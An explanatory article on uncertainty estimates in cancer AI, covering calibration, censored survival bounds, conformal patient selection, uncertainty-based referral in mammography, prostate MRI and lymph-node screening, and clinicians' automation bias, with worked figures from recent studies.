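Researchers can test models on unfamiliar data more easily in the laboratory, where the outcome of a treatment is known within days. *Leveraging uncertainty estimates for drug response prediction in cancer cell lines* (Iversen, Renard and Baum, 2026) used 292,165 measurements of how strongly 367 drugs inhibited 924 lines of cultured cancer cells. The researchers trained models to predict the response from the cells' gene activity and the drug's chemical structure, then tested them on cell lines left out of training.

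The best methods predicted a mean m and a standard deviation s for each pair of drug and cell line. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the interval m ± 1.645s should contain the true response 90% of the time. The table compares five of the seven methods. The calibration gap is the average difference between stated and actual coverage across all interval levels from 0% to 100%.

| Method | Mean squared error, all pairs | Mean squared error, most certain 10% | Calibration gap |
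|---|---|---|---|
| One network predicting m and s | 0.237 | 0.077 | 0.01 |
| Ensemble of ten such networks | 0.235 | 0.084 | 0.02 |
| Evidential network | 0.255 | 0.089 | 0.03 |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | 0.220 | 0.105 | 0.10 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.255 | 0.192 | 0.34 |

The ensemble's 90% intervals contained close to 90% of the measured values, and its squared error was 64% lower on the most certain tenth of the pairs. Dropout's intervals were far too narrow, but they came only from the spread between ten runs and included no predicted variance for measurement noise. The comparison therefore shows a weakness of that setup more than of dropout in general.

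Iversen and colleagues then trained the models on one collection of drug tests and applied them to others. When only the cells and the laboratory's drug measurements differed, uncertainty barely separated new from familiar data, with an AUROC of about 0.6. The separation was clearer for leukaemia samples taken from patients, and clearest when gene activity in the new collection had been measured with a different technology. Disagreement within the ensemble detected that last change, but the single network's predicted variance did not, although it had ranked errors well on familiar data.

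Even the calibrated models would be a weak basis for choosing a patient's drug. The correlation between the ensemble's predictions and the true responses was 0.88 across all pairs but typically 0.44 within a single drug, because much of the overall correlation came from differences in potency between drugs. The cell data also didn't capture the effects of the immune system or a drug's side effects.

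### When follow-up ends before the outcome

Patients can leave a study early. If a patient moves away after 14 months, researchers know that the patient was alive at that point, but not whether they survived for two years. *Training-set conditionally valid prediction sets with right-censored data* describes this as right-censoring, where the time to the event is known only to exceed the length of follow-up.

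MacRae and colleagues excluded patients with less than two years of follow-up, which reduced the tumour-control group from 400 to 340. Excluding these patients is simple but can distort the estimated risk. Suppose that, of 100 patients, 20 die within a year, 40 leave the study alive before two years, and 40 are alive at two years. Excluding the 40 who left gives a two-year death rate of 20/60, or 33%. If all 40 survived to two years, the true rate was 20%.

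Dünger and colleagues point out two further complications in predicting recurrence. A patient may die of another illness before the cancer can return, and the recorded date of recurrence depends on how often the hospital scans its patients. A model can therefore appear wrong because a hospital scanned less often.

Hong (2026), in *A Multi-Cohort Validation of Censoring-Aware Conformal Lower Predictive Bounds*, tested survival predictions from tumour slides. The software gives each patient a number of days that they should outlive with 90% probability. Hong estimated the coverage of these lower bounds with a formula that corrects for lost patients:

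coverage ≈ (1/n) × Σᵢ [1 if patient i is known to have lived to Lᵢ, otherwise 0] / G(Lᵢ)

Here Lᵢ is the patient's bound and G(Lᵢ) is the probability that follow-up lasts that long. If 100 patients all have a bound of 300 days, G is 0.6, and 54 are known to be alive on day 300, the estimated coverage is 54/60, or 90%. If 61 are known to be alive, the estimate is 102%, which is impossible. The method also assumes that patients who leave have the same prospects as those who stay. If patients stop attending because they are getting worse, the estimate will be too high.

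Hong compared two ways to set the bounds. The simple method treats the date of last contact as the date of death, which makes the bounds too cautious. The other method estimates when follow-up would have ended for patients who died, and calibrates on patients whose follow-up could have reached a chosen cut-off. Early conformal methods required that end date for every patient, according to *History-Aware Conformal Prediction Sets for Censored Time-to-Event Outcomes* (2026). The table gives averages over 18 network designs.

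| Cancer | Simple method: coverage | Median bound | Censoring-aware method: coverage | Median bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney, clear cell | 94.9% | 135 days | 91.3% | 313 days |
| Kidney, papillary | 99.5% | 54 days | 98.5% | 253 days |
| Lung adenocarcinoma | 94.4% | 39 days | 92.2% | 109 days |
| Stomach | 95.9% | 43 days | 93.3% | 89 days |
| Womb lining | 98.4% | 140 days | 98.2% | 286 days |

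The censoring-aware bounds were longer and mostly closer to the target. In simulated data, where every survival time was known, their coverage was 91.3%. But a bound of 109 days is of limited help in planning lung cancer treatment. When Hong averaged the gain over individual lung cancer patients, it was only 7 days, which is consistent with no gain.

Coverage dropped sharply when Hong used a version that adapts the bound within low-, middle- and high-risk groups. It was below 90% in all 15 groups, ranging from 25% to 80%, and was lowest for low-risk patients in every cancer. Predicting survival over 16 time intervals instead of 4 brought overall coverage back to about 89% in the two cancers tested, but the worst groups still had only 74% and 77%. The exact figures are uncertain because some groups had few deaths, but they are still a reason to report coverage by risk group, since the bounds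 may be least reliable for patients told they are low-risk.

A newer method makes better use of incomplete records. If a patient leaves the study on day 400, they have already outlived a predicted lower bound of 300 days, so the prediction can count as correct even though the survival time is unknown. *Conformal prediction for censored life history data* (Mao, 2026) extends this idea to other outcomes, such as time without relapse in a German breast cancer study. In simulations, using the partial records gave narrower intervals with similar coverage.

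### Selecting patients with a low risk

For many decisions, identifying a group of low-risk patients is more useful than giving an interval for each patient. For example, a trial of gentler treatment might accept only patients with at least a 90% chance of surviving the next few months. Sesia and Svetnik (2025), in *Distribution-Free Selection of Low-Risk Oncology Patients for Survival Beyond a Time Horizon*, tested this kind of selection on records of 7,000 people with advanced lung cancer. They trained a survival model on 5,000 patients, calibrated the selection rule on 1,000 and applied it to the other 1,000, repeating the split 100 times.

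The uncalibrated rule selected the largest group whose predicted survival averaged above 90%. The calibrated rule used conformal prediction with a target death rate of 10%. Each death rate in the table is a range because some patients' outcomes are unknown. The lower figure is the rate if all of those patients survived, and the higher figure is the rate if they all died.

| Time ahead | Selected without calibration | Death rate | Selected with calibration | Death rate |
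|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 833 | 9–12% | 874 | 10–12% |
| 3 months | 711 | 11–15% | 570 | 10–14% |
| 6 months | 501 | 17–24% | 140 | 10–18% |
| 9 months | 392 | 23–34% | 17 | 12–26% |

At nine months, a rule based on the model's uncalibrated probabilities would have classified 392 patients as low-risk, and at least 23% of them died. Calibration prevented most of these misclassifications by classifying very few patients as low-risk. With two other survival models, the uncalibrated rule was too cautious, so a developer cannot assume which way a model will err.

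The average death rate at nine months can also understate the risk to selected patients. The calibrated rule selected anyone in only 30% of the splits. Counting the empty groups as having no deaths lowers the average to 4–8%, which meets the target, but the patients it did select died at a rate of 12–26%. Sesia and Svetnik therefore recommend selecting nobody when the rule would often find no low-risk patients. They prefer a stricter method for small groups, and its main version selected nobody at nine months.

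### When the prediction changes the treatment

All these checks compare predictions with what happened under the treatment patients received, which can mislead if doctors act on the model. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients near the end of life. It gives it only to those with the best predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours, but fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation. The table adds invented numbers to this example.

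| Tumour | Six-month survival when everyone is treated | Six-month survival when the model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 70% | 70% (treated) |
| Fast-growing | 40% | 20% (untreated) |

When treatment is withheld from patients with fast-growing tumours, 20 more in every 100 die within six months. If there are equally many patients with slower-growing tumours, the model's AUROC for predicting survival rises from 0.65 to 0.75, because survival now differs more between the two groups. An ensemble would give no warning of this harm, because all its networks learned from treated patients.

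Calibration changes in this example, since the model predicts 40% survival for a group in which 20% survive. But it would also change if doctors used a model to find undertreated patients and saved some of them. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove, for a simple case with two patient groups, that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, no outcomes changed and the model was useless for their decisions. A hospital therefore needs to compare patients' outcomes with and without the model, ideally in a randomised trial.

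Evidence of that kind is missing for uncertainty scores. Dünger and colleagues cite a review of uncertainty methods in radiotherapy that found no study of how these methods affect users' decisions. *Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC* presents a prototype display for clinicians, but its data came from only 27 patients with lung cancer. The two reported coverage figures, 78% and 82% against a target of 80%, differ by about one patient. They also exclude another eight patients who had no recorded response, some because of severe side effects after the first round of treatment. Some of these patients might have needed a warning most.

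## Letting the model decide confident cases and refer the rest

A threshold on the uncertainty score lets a model decide confident cases alone and refer the rest. This differs from showing the score to clinicians who still make every decision. The work saved depends on the share of cases the model decides, and the harm depends on its errors on those cases.

Most of the evidence comes from breast screening, where many programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram although nearly all are normal. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a 2026 review, found that researchers most often tested AI as a replacement for one of the two radiologists, with another radiologist settling disagreements. Other workflows let AI clear very low-risk examinations on its own, which removed 20% to 70% of all examinations from the radiologists' workload. Some also let AI recall the women with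 the highest scores for further tests without a radiologist's decision.

### Setting the threshold from costs

A missed cancer, a false recall and a reading by radiologists all have costs. Let M be the cost of a missed cancer, F of a false recall and R of a reading, and let p be the probability of cancer. If radiologists find a share s of cancers and recall a share f of healthy women, the expected costs are:

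cost of clearing = p × M

cost of automatic recall = (1 − p) × F

cost of referral = R + p(1 − s)M + (1 − p)fF

The software should choose the option with the lowest expected penalty. The table uses invented penalties of 1 for a reading, 20 for a false recall and 1,000 for a missed cancer. It assumes radiologists find 90% of cancers and recall 2% of healthy women.

| Probability of cancer | Clear | Recall | Refer | Cheapest |
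|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0 | 20.0 | 1.5 | Clear |
| 1% | 10.0 | 19.8 | 2.4 | Refer |
| 30% | 300.0 | 14.0 | 31.3 | Recall |

With these values, the software should clear women whose probability of cancer is below about 0.16%, recall those above 16%, and refer everyone in between. If a missed cancer were counted as twice as harmful, the limits would fall to about 0.08% and 8%. The upper limit falls too because radiologists miss some cancers in the women referred to them.

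The formulas use only the average probability, so disagreement between networks is useful only when it identifies patients for whom that average is likely to be wrong. The formulas also assume that radiologists are equally accurate on every mammogram, which is unrealistic.

CoDoC (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2023) does not make that assumption. It learns when to defer to a clinician by using past cases that have a model score, a clinician's decision and a confirmed diagnosis. It refers a new case if clinicians were wrong less often than the model on past cases with similar scores, and otherwise uses the model's answer. The model can therefore decide a case even when its score is uncertain, if clinicians did no better on such cases. *Simulating workload reduction with an AI-based prostate cancer detection pathway* (Fransen, Bosma and colleagues, 2025) reports that CoDoC could reduce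 radiologists' work in screening for breast cancer and tuberculosis, but that its performance varied with the institution and the equipment manufacturer.

### Missed cancers and saved readings

Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026) say in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* that putting a price on a missed cancer is hard to justify, economically or ethically. They instead show a clinic how many cancers it would miss at each threshold. They applied Mirai, an open-source model that predicts the risk of breast cancer within a year, to 114,229 past screening mammograms from one American centre. Cancer followed within 12 months of 864 of these mammograms (0.76%).

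Some of these were interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds after radiologists have read a mammogram as normal. If AI clears such a case, it repeats the radiologists' mistake but adds no harm. The table therefore separates out the cancers that radiologists had caught.

| Mirai score at or below which AI clears | Examinations cleared | Cancers among them | Of these, caught by radiologists |
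|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10% | 3 | 2 |
| 0.05 | 36% | 49 | 30 |
| 0.10 | 56% | 123 | 75 |
| 0.20 | 75% | 223 | 141 |

Raising the threshold from 0.05 to 0.20 would save another 44,093 examinations and avoid 3,359 false recalls, but would miss another 111 cancers that radiologists had caught. That is one missed cancer for about every 400 examinations saved, compared with one for every 1,370 at 0.05.

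Radiologists might make up for some of these misses by finding more cancers among the remaining examinations, since they would have fewer to read and a larger share would show cancer. At a threshold of 0.05, the remaining examinations included 129 cancers that radiologists had originally missed. They would have to catch 30 of these, or 23%, to offset the misses. Bernstein and colleagues assume 30% for illustration and conclude that this threshold would cause no overall increase in missed cancers, but they stress that the true figure is unknown. At 0.20, only 66 such cancers remained, so catching all of them would not offset the 141 lost.

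The 0.20 threshold came from Youden's index, which adds sensitivity and specificity. Bernstein and colleagues call it mathematically optimal, but with 864 cancers and 113,365 healthy examinations, missing one more cancer lowers the index as much as clearing 131 more healthy examinations raises it. Nobody chose that ratio, which depends only on how common cancer was in the data.

### Forty thousand Dutch mammograms

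In *AI Should Read Mammograms Only When Confident* (2025), Sarah Verboom and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center tested a workflow in which AI could clear or recall women automatically. They used 41,469 past examinations of 15,522 women from the Dutch screening programme in Utrecht, according to RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025). Radiologists had found 332 cancers at screening, and another 34 had appeared between screenings (interval cancers).

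Cancer was present in less than 1% of examinations, so a program that always answered "normal" would have been 99.1% accurate without finding any cancers. High accuracy on confident cases would therefore be weak evidence that the workflow found cancers, so Verboom and colleagues compared its recall and cancer detection rates with those of double reading.

The model, made by ScreenPoint Medical, gave each examination a probability of malignancy and an uncertainty score. When the uncertainty was low, it cleared women with a low probability and recalled those with a high one. Two radiologists read the remaining examinations. The researchers divided the women into two equal groups, set the thresholds on the first and tested the workflow on the second.

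The ASCO Post's *Hybrid AI Approach With Uncertainty Quantification for Mammography Reading* reports that researchers compared eight uncertainty scores. The best was the entropy of the average probability for the most suspicious region. Setting a threshold on this score is equivalent to setting a lower and an upper limit on the probability. The table shows the results.

| | Double reading | Hybrid workflow |
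|---|---|---|
| Examinations read by radiologists | 100% | 61.9% |
| Recalls per 1,000 examinations | 23.9 | 23.6 |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 examinations | 6.7 | 6.6 |

Neither rate differed significantly between the two workflows. The ASCO Post prints the rates as percentages, which makes them ten times too high. The 332 cancers found at screening would give a rate of 8.0 per 1,000 across the full dataset, so the published detection rates appear to leave some of them out.

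The score separated easier examinations from harder ones. The model's AUROC for detecting cancer was 0.96 when it was confident and 0.87 when it was uncertain. Its sensitivity was 85.4%, compared with 88.9% for double reading. Younger women with dense breasts were more likely to get an uncertain result, so radiologists would read more of their mammograms.

Two cases show referral working as intended. Women aged 63 and 67 had invasive cancers that the model scored at 44 and 40, too low for a recall. The uncertainty scores were high, at 0.98 and 0.86, so the workflow would have sent both cases to radiologists.

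The workflow would have missed one cancer that screening had found. The patient was 52 and had ductal carcinoma in situ, an early cancer confined to the milk ducts, which showed up as small calcifications. The model gave her a score of 30 with an uncertainty of 0.57, low enough to count as confident. The first radiologist read her mammogram as normal and the second as suspicious, and she was recalled only after arbitration. Her score of 30 cannot mean a 30% risk of cancer, since a risk that high would justify a recall under almost any reasonable tradeoff between missed cancers and unnecessary recalls.

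The model would have made 19% of the recall decisions without a radiologist. AJMC reports that the researchers suggest a version in which AI decides alone only when it is confident that the probability of cancer is low. Radiologists would then check the automatic recalls, about 4.5 per 1,000 examinations, which would raise their share of the reading by only about half a percentage point. Verboom reports that most women want at least one radiologist to read their mammogram, a preference this version would also address.

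The simulation could understate the model's benefit. If the model recalled a woman whom radiologists had sent home, the old records would show a cancer only if one was diagnosed later. On the other hand, the 38% saving is measured in examinations rather than reading time, and the uncertain examinations may take longer to read. Verboom told AJMC (2025) that the numbers would probably differ in countries such as the United States, where a single radiologist usually reads each mammogram.

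### Spread or average on prostate MRI

Fransen and colleagues tested whether disagreement between networks would select safer cases than the average probability would. They trained 15 networks on 7,756 prostate MRI examinations from one Dutch hospital and used them to detect clinically significant cancer in 1,612 examinations from three other centres. One uncertainty score used the distance of the average probability from 0.5, where a larger distance meant more certainty. The other used the standard deviation of the networks' probabilities.

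The two measures can give opposite results, as in the earlier example of four models that all gave a probability of 0.5. For the study's two example patients, both measures indicated more certainty for the one with an average of 0.70 and a spread of 0.05 than for the one with an average of 0.57 and a spread of 0.25.

The table gives the AUROC for detecting significant cancer among the cases that each score classed as certain.

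| Centre | Distance from 0.5: AUROC | Answered share | Spread: AUROC | Answered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University hospital, Groningen | 0.72 | 67% | 0.72 | 33% |
| Martini hospital, Groningen | 0.68 | 66% | 0.78 | 34% |
| University hospital, Trondheim | 0.91 | 63% | 0.95 | 31% |

Spread did better than distance at two centres and equally well at the third, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Spread also kept only about half as many cases, so part of its advantage may come from being more selective. A fair comparison would have both scores keep the same share of cases. Between 81% and 92% of the cases that were certain by spread were also certain by distance, so the choice would often make no difference. The results do not overturn the findings in thyroid ultrasound and Swedish lymph-node slides, where scores based on the average ranked errors better than disagreement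 did.

The researchers then used spread to let AI read the most certain cases and kept the radiologists' original decisions for the rest. AI could read 20% of examinations at the first centre and 10% at the second with a statistically significant gain in sensitivity, but only if the hospitals accepted a specificity 10 percentage points lower. For every 100 men without significant cancer, that means 10 more false alarms, which can lead to unnecessary biopsies. In Trondheim, the gain was not significant even when AI read only 10% of examinations. When the researchers allowed specificity to fall by only 5 points, no centre had a significant gain.

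The test also favoured the radiologists. Men whose scans they judged low-risk had no biopsy and counted as cancer-free, so the study could not detect cancers the radiologists missed in these men. The thresholds in the table were set on the same cases used to report the results, which favours the model. The best threshold for spread was 0.094 at the first centre and 0.037 in Trondheim, so Fransen and colleagues recommend setting it separately at each institution.

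### No missed metastases in the lymph nodes

*High-sensitivity pan-cancer AI assessment of lymph node metastasis via uncertainty quantification* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents UPATHLN, a system for finding metastases in lymph nodes. The researchers developed and tested it on 26,229 nodes from patients with cancers of 14 organs. They report 100% sensitivity after referral and a 73.2% reduction in the number of negative nodes that pathologists had to review.

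Zuraw explains in *UPATHLN* that the uncertainty score comes from a separate small network. The researchers first trained the main classifier and fixed its weights, then trained the small network to predict the classifier's loss on an image. If the loss is cross-entropy, a probability of 0.95 for the correct answer gives a loss of 0.05, and a probability of 0.05 gives a loss of 3.0. The true answer for a new lymph node is unknown, but the small network can estimate the loss from the image features. Nodes with a high estimated loss go to a pathologist.

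In a test on more than 16,000 nodes, the classifier alone missed 60 metastases, and the uncertainty score flagged all 60. Flagging a quarter of the nodes at random would have caught about 15. The 100% figure holds only if pathologists diagnose every flagged node correctly, so it describes the classifier and pathologists together, not the classifier alone.

A perfect result can still hide a real risk of missing cancer. If the system misses a share q of positive cases, and the cases are independent, the probability of seeing no misses among n positives is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest miss rate that is reasonably compatible with a perfect score:

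q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, a model that misses none of 20 positive cases could still have a true miss rate as high as about 15%. If it still misses none, that upper limit falls to about 1% with 300 cases and 0.1% with 3,000.

In UPATHLN, the score flagged all 60 of the classifier's misses, so by the rule, the true share it fails to flag could be as high as 3/60, or 5%. At that rate, in another test set of the same size and kind, an average of three metastases would be missed by the classifier and not flagged by the score. The true limit is somewhat higher because several nodes often come from one patient, which reduces the independent evidence.

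The test included cancers of seven organs that were absent from training, and the system missed none of their metastases either. But each of these cancers supplied only part of the test set, so the upper limit on its miss rate is higher. A hospital would need about 300 positive nodes from penile cancer alone to rule out a 1% miss rate for that cancer.

Flag rates also varied widely. They were typically 5% to 10% for unfamiliar cancers but 30.2% for penile cancer, whose cells look unusual. In lung cancer patients, the system flagged 32.6% of nodes, often because they contained soot from smoking or polluted air. Soot doesn't affect this diagnosis, so many of those reviews would find nothing. A hospital that treats mostly lung cancer would therefore probably see a smaller saving than 73.2%.

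### Referral to another test

When a model is uncertain, the system can request another test instead of sending the case straight to a clinician. *Uncertainty-aware AI for tumor subtyping with histology and immunohistochemistry* (Hosseini, Hannetel and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that classifies kidney cancers into subtypes with different prognoses and treatments. It first examines an ordinary slide and accepts the answer if confidence is high. If confidence is low, it requests immunohistochemistry, a stain that shows which proteins the tumour cells contain, and another model analyses the result.

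About a quarter of cases needed the extra stain. Patient-level accuracy was 97.5% in cross-validation and 95% on slides from other centres, where the researchers also used software to make the colours more alike. Both accuracy figures combine cases with and without the stain. If three quarters of the outside cases skipped the stain, the error rate among those cases was at most about 7%, the rate if they accounted for all the mistakes.

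The stain is a further test that suits aleatoric uncertainty. The earlier cost formulas still apply, with the price of the stain replacing that of a reading. The stain would help less with a tumour that is not a kidney cancer, because the second model may also have no correct answer to choose.

### Evidence from trials

The breast, prostate and lymph-node results above come from simulations on past cases. These simulations assume that radiologists would read the referred cases exactly as they did before, even though their workload and the share of cancers among those cases would have changed. In a prospective trial, researchers fix the workflow before applying it to new patients.

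Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues (2026) ran such a trial in Spain with 31,301 women, screened between March 2022 and January 2024. AI classified low-risk mammograms as normal, and two radiologists read the others with AI support. Every mammogram also went through standard double reading, so the researchers could compare the two strategies on the same women.

The AI strategy reduced readings by 63.6%, according to *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms*, a page from the software's manufacturer, ScreenPoint Medical. It also found more cancers, according to AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. Clearing mammograms cannot find additional cancers, so the gain must have come from AI support on the others. The trial is stronger evidence than a simulation, but no woman depended on the AI's decision alone, because radiologists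 also read the mammograms it cleared. The trial also selected cases by their estimated risk of cancer, without a separate uncertainty score.

Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds, provide a later check on any screening strategy because they include cancers that every reader missed. In MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden, sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% with standard double reading, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups, according to epocrates. Sensitivity here is the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening. Radiologists still read every mammogram, so the result supports reducing two readings to one but does not show that the remaining reading can be dropped.

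### Does any system decide alone?

On 2 September 2026, the Berlin company Vara announced European certification for software that reports clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist. The approval is Class IIb, and all other examinations still go to radiologists, according to *AI Can Now Clear Some Mammograms Without a Radiologist's Review* (TechRepublic, 2026). RT Medical reports that no regulator had previously authorised similar software in breast imaging.

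Vara's researchers had earlier simulated a similar division of work on German screening data. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI* reports that they estimated it could reduce workload by up to 70%. The company's PRAIM study followed 461,818 women in routine German screening and found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without. But a radiologist remained responsible for every mammogram in PRAIM, so its detection rates do not show how many cancers the software would miss on its own.

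The legal position is also unsettled. Fransen and colleagues interpret the EU's AI Act as barring autonomous AI in high-risk medical settings, with few exceptions. The company Vara interprets it as requiring continuous human oversight, and provides this through a system that tracks equipment, recall rates and cancer detection at each site. If any of these moves outside set limits, the system returns the site to full radiologist reading.

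Such monitoring can detect a change in recall rates quickly, but missed cancers take longer to appear. If a site cleared 10,000 women a year and its misses doubled from 5 to 10, staff would have only five extra cancers to notice, and many of those might not appear for months or until the next screening round. Radiologists could find evidence earlier by reading a random sample of cleared mammograms, but a sample of 1,000 would contain, on average, only one of the 10 missed cancers.

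Certification permits autonomous use, but hospitals have not necessarily adopted it. Vara itself wrote in September that screening programmes would not adopt it "tomorrow". In New South Wales, AI has replaced one of the two initial readers for first-time screening mammograms, but a radiologist still reads each one (Rough, 2026, *Mammogram-reading software to fill holes left by looming radiologist shortage*). A British trial of 700,000 women at 30 sites is testing AI as a replacement for the second reader only (Yesil, 2026, *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*). As of early December 2026, there is no public evidence that any breast-screening programme lets AI clear mammograms alone in routine care.

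## Showing uncertainty to clinicians who make the decision

In most hospitals, a clinician reads the case and treats the AI model's output as advice. This protects the patient only if the clinician notices when the advice is wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it, makes clinicians less likely to notice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that researchers first described this bias in aviation and later in clinical software.

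Many AI products give clinicians little help in deciding when to be sceptical. "The software will never say that it doesn't know," a radiologist said in an interview for *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*. A visible uncertainty signal is meant to help clinicians follow the model only when it is likely to be right and otherwise trust their own reading.

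### How often clinicians follow wrong advice

In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports the share of mammograms the radiologists rated correctly.

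| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The overall harm depends on how often the software is wrong. With 30% of suggestions wrong, as in the last 40 cases, the very experienced radiologists would be right about 71% of the time. If only 5% were wrong and the radiologists behaved the same way, they would be right about 80% of the time. But they might check less carefully if errors were that rare.

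How an AI error affects radiologists also depends on the kind of error. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a study by Taib and colleagues that used 60 mammograms and real AI software. In 14 cases the AI had missed a cancer. Unaided radiologists found 71% of these cancers, but radiologists using the AI found only 39%. Eye-tracking showed slightly fewer fixations per second when they used the AI, which Taib and colleagues interpret as a less thorough search. In another 14 cases the AI had marked something harmless, and radiologists' specificity was higher with the AI (39%) than without it (21%). The greater danger was therefore in images where the AI had marked nothing. An uncertainty score that appears only beside marked lesions would not warn radiologists about these images.

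Reading the case first does not fully prevent clinicians from following wrong AI advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. The advice improved their performance overall, but they showed a 7% rate of automation bias, meaning that an expert gave up a correct estimate after seeing a wrong one from the AI. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

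Clinicians can also interpret an image correctly and still act on bad advice. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested residents in breast imaging with deliberately wrong risk estimates. In 19.4% of the cases where residents chose the correct BI-RADS category, they changed the patient's management to follow the estimate, which recording the category alone would not have shown.

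A general warning may not help much. Clinicians reading chest X-rays followed incorrect advice even after researchers told them that the system was unreliable, according to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an experiment in which wrong advice reduced accuracy whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or a person. A warning about a specific case might work better, because the clinician would know where to look harder.

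### Three zones for mammograms

At the 2026 annual meeting of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Young-Tak Kim, Manisha Bahl and colleagues presented a test of this idea. Their software put each mammogram into one of three zones. It treated the AI's positive predictions as reliable in the rule-in zone and its negative predictions as reliable in the rule-out zone. In the uncertain zone, it advised radiologists to rely on their own assessment. The table gives the results reported in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026). The negative predictive value is the share of negative readings that were correct.

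| | Sensitivity | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 61.7% | 66.4% |
| With standard AI | 73.3% | 71.1% |
| With uncertainty zones | 95% | 94.6% |

The article gives the last sensitivity as 95% in its text but 93% in its summary. The predictive values suggest that 95% is correct, because the measures are linked:

NPV / (1 − NPV) = (specificity × healthy cases) / [(1 − sensitivity) × cancers]

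If sensitivity was 95%, specificity with the zones was about 1.2 times its unaided level. If sensitivity was 93%, specificity must have been about 1.6 times its unaided level, for example 97% instead of 60%. An increase that large is hard to reconcile with Bahl's statement that specificity did not differ significantly. Positive predictive value and the AUROC for detecting cancer did not differ significantly either.

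The same formula implies that roughly half the cases were cancers, compared with less than 1% in screening. Radiologists may read differently when cancer is that common. These radiologists found 61.7% of cancers unaided, whereas double reading found 88.9% in the Dutch screening data. The set therefore probably also contained difficult cancers, which leave more room for improvement. Hall does not report how many radiologists or mammograms the study included, and Bahl calls for larger studies in varied screening populations.

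The radiologists' average sensitivity would also rise if they followed an accurate AI more often, so the increase does not show that they became more selective about when to follow it. To test for selectivity, researchers would need separate results for the cases the AI got wrong, especially those it wrongly placed in a reliable zone.

### What "reliable" means

In February, most of the same group had published a method for setting three such zones, although Hall does not say whether the RSNA study used it. In *Defining operational safety in clinical artificial intelligence systems* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), clinicians choose a minimum predictive value for the rule-out zone and another for the rule-in zone. The software then finds the highest score below which enough past cases were free of cancer to meet the first minimum, and the lowest score above which enough had cancer to meet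 the second. Scores in between are classed as uncertain.

The target applies to the zone as a whole. Suppose 900 mammograms score below 0.1 and one of them shows cancer, while another 100 score between 0.1 and 0.2 and nine of them show cancer. That makes 10 cancers in 1,000 cases, so a rule-out zone ending at 0.2 meets a 99% target, even though 9% of the women with scores between 0.1 and 0.2 have cancer. A radiologist who sees only the words "reliable negative" cannot tell these women from the rest.

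The share of correct predictions in each zone also changes with how common cancer is, as it did for the biopsy recommendations in the thyroid study. A hospital therefore has to set the limits on cases that match its own patients instead of copying them from a study with a high proportion of cancers.

Kim and colleagues tested two commercial mammography products on 1,000 past cases. When they set the rule-out cutoff so that no cancers were missed, the product with the lower AUROC for detecting cancer (0.88 versus 0.93) cleared 290 healthy women, and the other cleared 167. This result is fragile because the lowest-scoring cancer determines the cutoff, so one unusual case can move it.

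Radiologists were least accurate in the rule-out zone, where they often marked healthy women as suspicious. The zones might help prevent false recalls, but in the RSNA study the reported gain was in finding cancers, and specificity did not improve significantly.

### When the reader is uncertain

Another approach is to use the clinician's uncertainty instead of the model's. *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening* (Ahmadinejad, Sadighi and colleagues, October 2026) reports a study of four junior radiologists in Iran with two to five years' experience in mammography. Each read 300 cases, 60 of them with cancer, first alone and then with the AI's marks and a risk score from 0 to 100. They could label a case uncertain by choosing BI-RADS 0 (incomplete) or 3 (probably benign).

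The researchers then used the recorded answers to calculate how two other arrangements would have performed. In the first, the AI decided the cases that the reader had left uncertain. The second, called the combined score, used the more suspicious of the reader's and the AI's opinions, unless the reader had found the breast entirely normal. The table shows the AUROC for detecting cancer on a scale of 0 to 100.

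| Arrangement | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Recall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader alone | 83.0 | 67.3% | 87.3% | 18.9% |
| Reader sees AI output for every case | 84.0 | 70.5% | 86.5% | About 20%* |
| AI decides the reader's uncertain cases | 84.3 | 70.5% | 91.1% | 15.9% |
| Combined score | 88.4 | 83.9% | 81.5% | 25.8% |

*Calculated from the other figures.

The combined score found the most cancers but also led to the most recalls. Letting the AI decide uncertain cases reduced recalls, and sensitivity was slightly higher than for the unaided readers, though the difference was not statistically significant. The paper's abstract gives the 91.1% specificity as the combined score's result, but the results table and discussion list it as the result of letting the AI decide uncertain cases.

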